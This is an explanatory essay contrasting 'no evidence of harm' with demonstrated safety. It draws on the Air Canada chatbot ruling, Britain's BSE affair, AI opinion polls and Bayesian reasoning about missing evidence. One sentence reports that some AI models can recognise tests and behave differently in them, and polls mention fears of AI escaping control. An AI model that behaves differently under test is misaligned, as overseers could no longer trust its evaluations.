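# Safety as the absence of evidence of harm, and how engineering definitions of safety differ

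## Harm, risk and two ways of calling something safe

People can mean two things by calling something safe. Sometimes they mean that nobody has shown it to cause harm, as with a ladder that has never slipped or a medicine that has made no one ill. At other times they mean that somebody has studied what could go wrong, estimated how likely and how bad it would be, and judged the risk acceptable. Engineers who work on aircraft or nuclear plants generally mean the second, and companies in such industries usually have to present their evidence before a system goes into use.

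For familiar objects, the two grounds for calling something safe tend to lead to the same conclusion. They lead to different conclusions when a system is new, or when its failures are rare or slow to show, all of which can be true of artificial intelligence (AI). Arguments over whether an AI system is safe are therefore often partly about which ground is good enough and who has to supply the evidence.

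### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is injury or loss to people, property or the environment. A scald from a kettle is a harm, and so is heat damage to the worktop under it. People disagree about what else counts. Safety engineering traditionally dealt with bodily injury and property damage, and it began to include psychological health and the environment only more recently, according to Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025). Some writers on AI want to add discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli considers these wrongs serious whether they are classed as safety issues or ethical ones.

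*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm. Its broad list of harms covers health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment, and it counts financial loss as harm to property. A wrong answer that costs a customer $600 is therefore a harm under the OECD's wording, but someone who counts only injuries would not record it. Some harms are also easier to count than others. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article on the same definitions, illustrates this by contrasting money lost with damage to a reputation.

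A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, by the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), explains that a tiger is always a hazard because its attack can cause serious injury. A tiger behind the fence of a zoo enclosure is unlikely to hurt anyone, while a hiker who meets one in the wild is in real danger. The difference is people's exposure to the tiger. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned components, gives the more technical example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along the pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot will not hit somebody every time this happens, but the condition makes a crash possible.

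Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A house fire is much less likely than a stubbed toe, but most people rightly spend more effort on preventing fires because the harm would be far worse. Engineers often multiply likelihood by severity, though according to the textbook chapter, rough labels such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are usually enough to decide which hazards to tackle first.

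Sources define hazard and risk differently, and BfR concedes that neither term has a standardised definition. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in its public explainer *Hazard vs. risk*, defines risk by likelihood, not severity. Perset and Aranda apply "AI hazard" to events as well as standing conditions, so a near miss counts as an AI hazard.

Few useful things carry no risk, so people also need a notion of acceptable risk, which is a level of risk that those entitled to decide have judged tolerable for a stated use. Commuters, for example, accept some chance of a crash when they drive to work. Habli stresses that no calculation can settle what is acceptable. One has to ask to whom the risk is acceptable and given what other considerations, because the people who gain from a system are often not the people it might hurt.

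### Who has to prove it, and how well

In law, whoever has the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses the argument if the evidence is missing. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before others accept the claim. The glossary of the DC Courts, the local courts of Washington, D.C., makes the same distinction.

Suppose a woman says that her neighbour's dog dug up her flower bed. If she has the burden of proof and no evidence, the neighbour pays nothing. If she has found muddy paw prints by the gate, the standard of proof determines whether they are enough. Courts use different standards for different purposes. Public.Law's *standard of proof* collects official definitions, including an Australian one that requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal matters and "on the balance of probabilities" in civil ones.

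When nobody knows whether a product is safe, the burden of proof determines whether it can be sold. Without enough research to settle the question, the product stays on sale if critics have to prove that it is dangerous, but stays off the market if the maker has to prove that it is safe.

### Two sentences that sound alike

Someone may call a product safe because "there is no evidence that it causes harm" or because "there is evidence that its risk is acceptably low". A listener may take these as the same reassurance.

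"No evidence of harm" means that nobody has recorded harm from the system, whether or not anyone looked carefully for it. "Demonstrated safety" means that someone has produced evidence and argument showing that the risk is acceptably low for a stated use. Neither guarantees that harm will never happen. According to the textbook chapter, a full guarantee of safety is impossible for any system of real complexity.

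The medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, advised anyone who hears that there is no evidence that A causes B to ask first whether there is simply no information at all. They gave the example of a trial that compared two treatments for a dangerous kind of internal bleeding in 100 patients, although the investigators had reported calculating that they needed 1,800. If one treatment really had been better by the margin the investigators considered worthwhile, the trial had only a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The investigators found none and declared the treatments equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

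That 5% is an example of detection power, the chance that a test or reporting system would reveal a harm or danger (or, as here, a difference) that exists. A smoke alarm with a flat battery has a detection power of zero, so its silence is not evidence that there is no fire.

How well people looked and whether they found anything are separate matters, which gives four cases:

| | Harm found | No harm found |
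|---|---|---|
| People looked well | The harm is real, and investigators can estimate how common and how severe it is. The risk may still be acceptable. | There is some reason to think that the harm is rare. How much depends on the detection power of the search. |
| People barely looked | The harm is real, and probably more common than the record suggests. | Nobody has learned much. Serious harm may or may not be occurring. |

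"There is no evidence of harm" is true in both boxes on the right. It applies both to a system that investigators have examined for years without finding any and to one that nobody has examined.

Drug trials show how much the quality of the search for harm can matter. *Better Reporting of Harms in Randomized Trials* (Ioannidis, Evans and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes passive surveillance, where researchers wait for patients to mention a problem, from active surveillance, where they ask specific questions or run tests at set times. Its example is a family of common anti-inflammatory painkillers that can cause stomach ulcers. Early trials compared the older drugs in this family with a placebo, while later trials compared them with newer drugs that had fewer stomach side effects. The later trials reported more than ten times as many ulcers because doctors regularly examined patients with an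 endoscope, a camera passed into the stomach, and used a more sensitive definition of an ulcer.

No single box in the table corresponds to demonstrated safety. A system that has had accidents can still be demonstrably safe in the engineer's sense. The textbook chapter's delivery robot would count as safe enough if its makers could show that its accidents are rare and much less frequent than those human operators cause. A system with no known harms may not qualify, even after a careful search, because the search may have covered only one sort of harm, or conditions milder than those of real use. Someone also still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

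### Ten thousand conversations and no recorded harm

Suppose an online shop that sells household goods uses an AI system to answer customers' questions about orders, returns and how to use the products. The system has held 10,000 conversations, and the shop has no record of harm from any of them. The system therefore has a clean record, meaning a period of testing or use in which nobody recorded any harm. The shop may have checked every transcript against its policies, or it may only have waited for complaints.

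In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from the answer gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the refund within the week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

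Anyone who read the transcript that day without knowing the fare rules would have seen a polite, relevant answer to a customer who then bought a ticket. The harm surfaced later, and it was recorded because Moffatt had kept a screenshot and pursued the matter for more than a year. If a customer had given up, or had never found out that the answer was wrong, the airline would have had no record of the harm.

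The ruling also illustrates the burden of proof. Moffatt had to prove the claim to the standard of "more likely than not", but Air Canada had to produce the terms of its tariff if it wanted to rely on them. It did not produce them, so it lost that part of the argument.

A satisfied user of the shop's system has seen one good conversation. To decide whether the system is safe, the user would mostly want to know whether the answer was correct, whether the shop will honour it, and whether other customers have had trouble. The user can check the answer about a refund by applying for one, but cannot see the other 9,999 conversations.

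A safety engineer would start with what could go wrong and look at the record later. The textbook chapter describes four steps: identify the hazards, find their possible causes, devise a measure against each hazard, and provide evidence that the measures are in place and effective. In the shop, one hazard is that the system states a returns policy that does not exist. An outdated page in its source material could cause this. The shop might require the system to answer such questions only from an approved text, and then test it with questions whose right answers are known. Other hazards, such as giving bad advice on mixing cleaning products or sending one customer's address to another, would need their own measures.

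The engineer would then ask how many of the 10,000 conversations somebody had checked, how long the shop had waited for delayed losses to appear, and whether the awkward cases had come up. The engineer would also ask what the AI system is connected to, because safety in this sense belongs to the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures. A model that drafts refund decisions for an employee to approve poses a different risk from the same model paying out refunds by itself.

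A regulator would also ask who is responsible for mistakes. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is partly responsible for consumer protection, and its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) covers AI systems that handle customer queries and process refunds. According to the law firm Ashurst's summary, a business is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. The summary in *Regulatory Outlook*, from the law firm Osborne Clarke, also includes regular monitoring, appropriate human oversight and quick action when an agent does not perform as expected. New Zealand's Commerce Commission took a similar position in November 2026. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), a firm can be liable under existing fair trading law if its chatbot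 promises a refund policy it does not offer. A regulator visiting the imaginary shop would want to see how it tested the system, how it watches for misleading answers, and how fast it corrects them. The number of complaints would be incomplete evidence, because customers who do not know they were misled have no reason to complain.

Experts, like lay people, sometimes call something safe when they only lack evidence of harm. Ioannidis and colleagues defined safety as "substantive evidence of an absence of harm" and added that people writing up clinical trials often misuse the word when there is simply no evidence of harm. Nearly two decades later, Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, still found that many trial reports "casually note" that a treatment was effective and safe, and they advised researchers to stop using the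 term.

Lay people sometimes ask for more than an absence of evidence of harm. For *Public perspective on potential treatment intervention harm in clinical trials*, Phillips, Bi and colleagues (2024) discussed the language of side effects with twelve members of the public, six in London and six in Aberdeen. Twelve volunteers are too few to represent the public, and the Aberdeen group was recruited through a panel that already advised researchers. Both groups took "safety" to refer to using a treatment as instructed, which ties the word to a stated use. The Aberdeen group wanted to know how likely the serious side effects were. It also wanted researchers to report how they had collected their data, having learned that patients mention different problems when prompted than when they speak up on their own.

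## What people outside the field mean by "safe"

The volunteers in London and Aberdeen associated "safety" with using a treatment as instructed. But the word has at least five everyday meanings, and an AI system can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another.

### Five everyday senses

Some people use "safe" to mean that there is no risk at all. A father whose daughter has a severe peanut allergy asks an AI recipe assistant whether a brand of curry paste is safe for her. He wants to hear that it contains no peanuts, and "almost certainly none" is not enough. Even if the assistant has answered thousands of such questions correctly and is more reliable than a busy waiter, he will not call it safe to rely on if it could get this one wrong. Hardly anything meets that standard, so engineers do not use it. It is still sensible when one failure could kill someone and the risk can be avoided as easily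 as by buying a different paste.

Others mean that nothing bad has happened. A woman who has asked a chatbot about her prescriptions every week for a year calls it perfectly safe because she has never come to harm. This is close to "no evidence of harm", though she is probably counting only what has happened to her and to people she knows. She has learned little about how the chatbot would handle a rare combination of drugs she has never asked about. By the same reasoning, a new chatbot would count as safe on the day it goes on sale, because nobody has used it yet, even though it may be worse than the one it replaces and nobody may have checked it.

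"Safe" can also mean less dangerous than the alternative. Someone leaving a party late at night might take a driverless taxi because the only other lift is with a friend who has been drinking. She can call the taxi safe while knowing that they sometimes crash. If a night bus were running, she might not call the taxi safe, although nothing about it would have changed.

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if an AI tool were proven to be more accurate. The poll questioned 1,397 adults, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributed the result to a lack of trust in AI. A more charitable explanation is that patients may expect a doctor and an AI tool together to catch more than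 the tool alone, and may be comparing those two options rather than the tool with the doctor. Accuracy is also not quite the same as safety, since a tool could be right more often overall and still miss more of the tumours that matter most.

Many people call something safe because they believe that someone responsible has checked it. A patient who learns that her hospital uses AI on its scans may reason that the hospital would not be allowed to use it otherwise. She does not know the error rate and trusts that someone else has asked about it. This is the everyday sense closest to demonstrated safety, but an engineer would cite the evidence itself rather than trust that someone had seen it. If the checker was careless, she will call a dangerous tool safe. A tool may also be harmless without anyone having inspected it, such as an app that identifies birds from photographs.

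Finally, "safe" can mean that something feels safe. The user of a companion chatbot that answers kindly at any hour may tell it things he would not tell a friend, and he would feel just as safe if the company were selling the conversations. A nervous passenger in a driverless car may feel unsafe throughout a journey that is less risky than driving herself. Air Canada's chatbot was polite and sounded confident when it gave Jake Moffatt the wrong rule about refunds, but neither quality helps in judging whether an answer is right.

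### How people use the word

Linguistic evidence supports the idea that "safe" has no single everyday meaning. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) studied how people use the nouns "risk", "safety" and "security" and the adjectives "risky", "safe" and "secure". They coded the words around each one and the grammatical constructions in which it appeared, then compared the resulting "behavioural profiles". The method is based on the idea that a word's context reveals its meaning. For instance, "safe from burglars", "safe to eat" and "safer than flying" are about different things.

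Boholm and colleagues found that "safe" and "safety" are widely used in so many senses that a single definition would be extremely difficult. Everyday usage only partly matched the distinctions that specialists draw between risk, safety and security. Specialists mostly define risk as a quantity, but in everyday language non-quantitative meanings of "risk" dominate and numerical ones are rare.

That last result is about "risk", but it also matters for "safe", because engineers define safety in terms of risk. When an engineer says the risk is low, she may have a probability in mind, such as one serious failure in a million hours. A listener who doesn't think of risk as a number has no reason to ask which number she means, or whether she has one.

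The study also found that people often use comparative forms of "safe", "secure" and "risky", such as "safer" and "riskier". Boholm and colleagues treat this as evidence against reading the words as absolute concepts. If "safe" could only mean "free of all risk", it would be hard to explain why people so readily call one risky thing safer than another.

People often say "safer", which is good evidence that they can think of safety in degrees, but weaker evidence about what they understand when an official or a company calls something "safe" without qualification. People say that one table is flatter than another even if they would call a table truly flat only when it has no bumps at all. In the same way, someone can talk about safer and less safe cars and still take "this car is safe" as a promise that nothing will go wrong.

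### "British beef is safe"

During the epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", British officials learned what some people hear when told that something is safe. BSE is a fatal brain disease of cattle, and officials acknowledged the first cases in November 1986. It closely resembled scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, and there was no evidence that eating sheep could give people Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), the best-known human disease of this type. This was reassuring, but according to van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, nobody could be sure that BSE had come from scrapie, or that it would behave like scrapie even if it had.

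In early 1988 a senior official at the Ministry of Agriculture told his colleagues that there was "no evidence that people can be infected", but that "we cannot say there is no risk". Ministers did not always make that distinction in their later public statements.

At the time, the lack of evidence of harm was only weak evidence of safety. No test could reliably detect the infection in live cattle before they showed symptoms. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite an estimate that, between mid-1988 and the end of 1989, people ate 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the usual incubation period. The first signs of human illness came only in 1995, when doctors began to find an unusual form of CJD in exceptionally young patients. If the disease took years to appear, few or no human cases would have been seen before then, even if people were already infected.

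The government had sick cattle destroyed from 1988, and in November 1989 it banned brains, spinal cords and certain other offal from human food. These precautions could only reduce people's exposure, and the ministry's scientists and expert advisers made sure senior policy-makers knew this. Some organs that might have carried the infection stayed on sale because they were commercially valuable.

In May 1990 a domestic cat was found to have a disease like BSE, which suggested that the infection could cross into species that do not catch scrapie. That month the government's expert committee on such diseases advised that too little was known to say categorically that there was no risk to humans. The committee also thought that insisting on zero risk was inappropriate. On 7 June the Minister of Agriculture assured Parliament that there was clear scientific evidence that British beef was "perfectly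 safe".

Sir Donald Acheson, the chief medical officer and the government's most senior medical adviser, told the later public inquiry that he had come under pressure to make a statement immediately after the news about the cat (Connor, 1998, *Medical chief 'forced to say beef was safe'*). He had wanted to wait a day for the expert committee to meet. The phrase agreed the day before was that people could eat beef "with confidence", but he followed the ministry and used the word "safely". He could not work out why he had done so. Looking back, he thought it would have been better to mention the uncertainty.

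Acheson recalled that most of the public seemed to accept his advice, although some of his public health colleagues did not. He realised only several years later that "for some people the word 'safe' without qualification means zero risk".

His successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, defended the word. According to FWi's *Safe beef 'did not mean zero risk'* (1998), a report on a farming news site, Calman told the inquiry he had meant the risk was negligible, not zero. He pointed out that a driver described as safe may still have an accident. He took "safe" to mean "free from unacceptable risk or harm", which is roughly how an engineer would define it.

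Calman's comparison with the driver fairly describes one ordinary use of "safe", but it is less convincing as a defence of what people were told about beef. Listeners know roughly how often careful drivers crash because they have spent their lives driving or riding in cars, but they had no such background knowledge about BSE. His assurances also depended on slaughterhouses obeying the offal ban, and he was shocked to learn that some had not. FWi reported that he had endorsed newspaper advertisements for beef that appeared as late as December 1995, when he had serious doubts about whether the ministry's measures were working. Calling something "safe" in the sense of "free from unacceptable risk" requires believing that the controls on the risk are working, so by then the assurance was hard to justify even by Calman's own definition.

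The government announced on 20 March 1996 that BSE had probably spread to people. In its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the BSE Inquiry found that officials had not concealed the growing evidence against the comparison with scrapie, but had failed to tell the public that transmission to humans now looked more likely. Some of the reassurances also failed to mention that beef was safe only if the precautions were properly observed. The Inquiry concluded that these statements therefore gave the impression that BSE could not spread to people at all, and that this impression was a significant factor in the public's "feeling of betrayal".

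People could reasonably take the Minister of Agriculture's words "perfectly safe" as a promise of no risk. The record therefore does not quite fit the view that the public wanted zero risk while experts meant something more sensible. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that ministers and officials repeatedly claimed a certainty they knew they did not have. They attribute this partly to the ministry's dual duty to promote the economic interests of farmers and the food industry and to protect the public from unsafe food.

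Some people already knew what Acheson discovered about the word "safe". In 1990 the expert committee drafted a document on the safety of beef for Acheson, the chief medical officer. The draft noted that some people insisted on an absolute guarantee of safety, and that no scientist could give one. This passage was among those removed before a ministry official forwarded the document to ministers, assuring them that the "most potentially inflammatory" passages had gone.

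Acheson also testified that a junior minister had pressed him to make a less carefully qualified statement about eggs, and that he refused. Infected eggs were causing several thousand cases of food poisoning a year, and some deaths. He had no such count of victims to cite when he was pressed about beef. A lack of recorded harm can make experts, as well as shoppers, less resistant to the word "safe".

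### What Americans say they want from AI

The officials in the BSE affair learned only after the event what people had understood. The Collective Intelligence Project, which tries to bring public input into decisions about technology, asked people beforehand, in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how 1,000 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, considered ways of finishing the sentence "When it comes to making AI safe for the public ...".

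Most participants voted on endings rather than writing their own. The website showed them two statements side by side, and they picked the one they preferred. Each statement got a priority score based on how often it won. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants added the other 44. The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants.

The highest-scoring statement, with 67, was that people should fully understand what these systems are and how they work. Its author added that "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. The lowest-scoring statement was that regulations and disclaimers should be removed so that AI could "run wild". When the Collective Intelligence Project sorted the statements by topic, oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every specific type of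 risk.

These answers come closest to using "safe" to mean that someone responsible has checked. None of the five leading statements treats an absence of recorded harm as enough. Two others that did fairly well, ranking 22nd and 33rd, called for looking for harm after an AI tool's release. One of them said developers should assess the models for risks and harms then, "not just before they are released". This would be active surveillance, of the kind that found so many more stomach ulcers in the drug trials.

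However, the exercise was not designed to find out what "safe" means, and its design favoured some answers. A sentence that begins with "I want to make sure" invites people to name a precaution. Someone who thinks AI is already safe because nothing has gone wrong would have trouble finishing it. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, and gave the example that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". People who would accept no risk were therefore unlikely to appear in the ranking. The organisers had a reason to prefer statements a company could act on, because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results.

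For its *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the polling company Civiqs conducted 10,890 online interviews between April and August 2025 and asked, "Do you generally trust AI technology to be safe?" Fewer than 1% trusted it completely and 18% mostly did. Another 37% did not trust it very much, 28% did not trust it at all, and the rest were unsure. More people, 33%, trusted AI to be helpful, so some respondents evidently thought it could be helpful without being safe.

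Civiqs then asked people how they thought AI was unsafe and sorted 4,565 written answers by main concern. The largest group, 21%, named mistakes and false information. Some of them wrote from experience, including one who had received wrong information "on several occasions", so they had something like evidence of harm, or at least of a hazard. Another 14% worried mainly about malicious use, and 12% about a lack of control and regulation, with one asking "Who is monitoring the experts". A further 8% feared that AI would become autonomous and escape human control. One of them thought AI was not yet advanced enough to be a problem but might be in ten or fifteen years.

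The last two groups call AI unsafe today because they worry about missing oversight or about events a decade away, which suggests that people outside the field don't always judge safety by the record.

But people may use a looser standard for "safe" than for "unsafe". Civiqs did not ask people who trusted AI why they did, and it excluded from its analysis the few who wrote that AI was not unsafe. These people are the most likely to have reasoned that AI was safe because nothing bad had happened.

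In the Civiqs survey, 72% of people who used AI every day in their personal lives called it a good thing, against 22% of those who never used it. Months of uneventful use could produce that confidence, but people who like AI may also use it more, and Civiqs warns that polling can't establish which explanation is right. The question was also about whether AI is good, and people can think a technology is good without thinking it is safe.

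### Polls about proof before release

Other pollsters have asked whether companies should have to show that AI is safe before building or releasing it. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that a majority did not support developing human-level AI until it could be "proven safe and controllable". About three-quarters wanted strong regulation, and they preferred pharmaceutical-style oversight to industry self-regulation.

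The comparison with pharmaceuticals is more informative than the word "proven". The maker of a new medicine has the burden of proof, but patients and regulators accept medicines with known side effects. So people who want AI treated like a drug want more than an absence of evidence of harm, but not necessarily zero risk. Someone who demands proof that AI is "controllable" may well want more certainty than a drug trial can give, because a system that escapes human control could be hard to withdraw.

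Small differences in wording change what a poll measures. The advocacy group Demand Progress published the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the Bullfinch Group carried out in September 2025. One question was whether AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe" before releasing them. The question did not mention cost, delay or how strong the proof would have to be. A respondent can agree while thinking of an absolute guarantee, a government inspection or a few weeks of testing.

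The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. An independent standard is a form of checking by someone responsible. People may want the checker to be independent because they distrust the leaders of AI companies, in whom 74% had little or no trust in the same poll.

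Respondents were more divided when pollsters offered several policies at once. When given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred slower development. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters that June, also found that most chose measures for safe deployment over an outright ban or a hands-off approach. Support for proof before release is real, but some people who agree with it in a yes-or-no question would probably settle for slower development and closer supervision if given the choice.

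"Until their safety can be evaluated" is also a weaker condition than "until they are proven safe". An evaluation can find that a system is dangerous and still meet the condition in the Quinnipiac question. Anyone who cites these polls as support for the same demand is grouping people who want an evaluation with people who want proof of safety.

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026 for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping it under human control. People who are already uneasy about the pace may agree to almost any proposal that sounds likely to slow AI down, whatever they understand by "safe".

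All of these polls were American. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed earlier surveys, mostly from North America and Europe, and warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, whom they ask and when. People in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Dreksler and colleagues also distinguish what people think about a technology from how they feel about it, and note that the vast majority of survey questions on AI are about what people think. Pollsters have therefore studied whether a system merely feels safe less than they have studied the other senses of "safe".

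Neither the Collective Intelligence Project nor any of these pollsters reported asking people whether an AI system is safe if nobody has recorded harm from it. Their surveys therefore provide no direct evidence that lay people equate safety with the absence of recorded harm, and the demands for oversight and for proof before release are evidence that many do not. The same people may still relax once they have used a system for a while without trouble.

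Researchers could test this directly by telling two groups of people that there is no record of harm from the 10,000 conversations handled by the shop's customer-service system. They would tell one group that an independent team had checked every transcript, and the other that the shop had only waited for complaints. If both groups were equally willing to call the system safe, people would be judging by the absence of recorded harm alone. If the second group were much more doubtful, people would be taking account of how well anyone had looked. Psychologists have found that people do this when they reason from missing evidence about medicines.

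## When missing evidence of harm is a reason to believe something is safe

How reassuring a clean record should be depends mostly on whether a danger would have shown up in it.

Logicians call reasoning from missing evidence an argument from ignorance, and it has had a reputation as a fallacy since the philosopher John Locke. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares two examples. The argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't is plainly bad. The other example is that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects, and scientists reason this way all the time. Both arguments rest on missing evidence, so something else must make the ghost argument weak.

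### Three premises

Applied to the online shop's customer-service system, the argument runs:

1. Nobody has recorded any harm from the system.
2. If the system were dangerous, somebody would probably have recorded harm by now.
3. Future use of the system will resemble past use.

So the system is probably safe. "Dangerous" here means that the risk is higher than the acceptable level.

People usually state only the first line and leave the rest to the listener. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses bear tracks to explain why the unstated line about detection matters. Someone who looks out of a cabin and sees no tracks in the snow has good reason to think that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left some. But she has no such reason if she hasn't looked outside, or if a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks.

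Someone who claims that nobody has recorded any harm can be wrong without knowing it. An employee may have kept quiet about a complaint to protect a colleague. The AI system's supplier may know of trouble at other shops and have chosen not to mention it. A customer whom the system misled about a price may have asked his bank to cancel the payment and never contacted the shop. Before relying on this claim, the shop's manager would need to find out who would have heard about any harm and whether they would have passed it on.

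The premise that harm would have come to light by now is often harder to defend. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a two-year guarantee may discover the mistake only when her kettle breaks. Another might follow bad advice on cleaning an oven, cough all evening and blame a cold. The system might also give a disastrous answer to a rare question about mixing two particular cleaning products, but nobody has asked it in 10,000 conversations. In all these cases, the record would show no harm even though the system was dangerous.

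A good record can also stop being relevant. The supplier may replace the underlying AI model with one that handled none of the 10,000 conversations. The shop may start selling swimming-pool chemicals, which would bring riskier questions. It may let the system pay out refunds that an employee used to approve. A record from testing has another weakness, because some AI models can recognise a test and may behave differently in it.

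Missing evidence of harm can still be a good reason to believe something is safe. *Informal Fallacies as Cognitive Heuristics in Public Health Reasoning* (Cummings, 2014) gives the example of scrapie, the sheep disease that British officials compared with BSE. Scrapie had been present in British sheep for some 250 years, and scientists had studied it since the 1940s. In 1987 a review of the world's research found no evidence that it had ever infected people. After such long exposure and so much research, it was reasonable to conclude that scrapie does not spread to humans. BSE was a new disease, so it had no such record.

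### How much silence should change a belief

In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued that the textbook examples of this supposed fallacy are merely weak arguments, and that other arguments of the same form are legitimate. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) developed this into a general theory in which an argument's strength depends on its content as well as its form. The theory uses Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief given new evidence.

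For a clean record, the new evidence is silence, meaning that no report of harm has come in. Its weight is a ratio:

weight of silence = chance of silence if the system is dangerous ÷ chance of silence if the system is safe

The revised odds that the system is dangerous are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the lack of evidence was equally likely whether the system was dangerous or safe, so the odds don't change. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more reassuring the lack of evidence is.

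Suppose the shop's manager starts with a 20% belief that the system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the system is safe, there is a 99% chance of no complaints. The other 1% allows for a false alarm, such as a customer who misread a correct answer. The shop only waits for complaints, which misses a dangerous system 90% of the time. After hearing none, the manager should multiply the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91, which lowers the belief only to about 18.5%.

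Among 1,000 such shops, 200 would have dangerous systems. After the poor search, 180 of the dangerous systems would still have clean records, as would 792 of the 800 safe ones. Dangerous systems would therefore make up 180 of the 972 clean records, or 18.5%.

Suppose every shop has trained staff check the transcripts and follow up with customers, and this search misses a dangerous system only 5% of the time. Then only 10 dangerous systems keep a clean record, along with the same 792 safe ones. The weight of silence is about 0.05, and the belief that a system with a clean record is dangerous falls to about 1.2%.

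The starting belief matters too, as the results for a more suspicious manager show:

| How often the search misses a dangerous system | Weight of silence | Belief in danger, starting from 20% | Belief in danger, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.91 | 18.5% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 11.2% | 43.1% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.2% | 7.0% |

Bayes' theorem does not supply a starting probability, and reasonable people may begin with very different estimates of how safe a new kind of system is. A good search for harm brings their estimates much closer together, while a poor one leaves them almost as far apart as before, which is a practical reason to fund a good one.

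A report of harm can change a belief much more than silence does. With the poor search, 20 of the 200 dangerous systems would produce a report, along with 8 of the safe ones through false alarms. One report should raise the manager's belief from 20% to about 71%, whereas silence lowers it by only 1.5 percentage points. Hahn and colleagues show that, for someone who starts out undecided, a positive finding is the stronger evidence whenever a test raises few false alarms but misses more of what it is meant to detect. They consider this common among clinical and psychological tests. But if a review caught 95% of dangerous systems and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones, an undecided person should trust its silence more than its warnings.

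Stephens argues that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false whenever somebody has searched and the search was more likely to find something if it was there. Finding nothing is then some reassurance, though he adds that we can't tell from this argument how much. The trial of bleeding treatments that Altman and Bland criticised gave almost none. It had a 5% chance of detecting a real difference. If the investigators used the usual statistical threshold, which gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when there is no difference, they were about equally likely to find nothing whether or not the treatments differed.

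The calculation so far applies only to the system that produced the record. Suppose the supplier updates the AI model after the search, and the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that the update has made the old record worthless. If it has, her belief would return to 20%. Averaging over the two possibilities gives about 6.9%, more than five times the 1.2% she had reached after the search.

The method's weak point is that its inputs are often guesses. Few shops know how often their complaints system misses a danger. The manager could roughly estimate this by adding transcripts with known mistakes to the pile and counting how many the reviewers catch, but the estimate would cover only the kinds of mistake she had thought of. Sorting systems into "dangerous" and "safe" is also a simplification, since risk comes in degrees.

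We also can't use the calculation to decide who should have the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reject the common view that the ghost argument fails because it shifts this burden onto the sceptic. They argue that missing evidence is sometimes an adequate reason to believe something, so a critic must first explain why it is inadequate for ghosts. Their own explanation is that we doubt we could detect ghosts and had little reason to believe in them to begin with.

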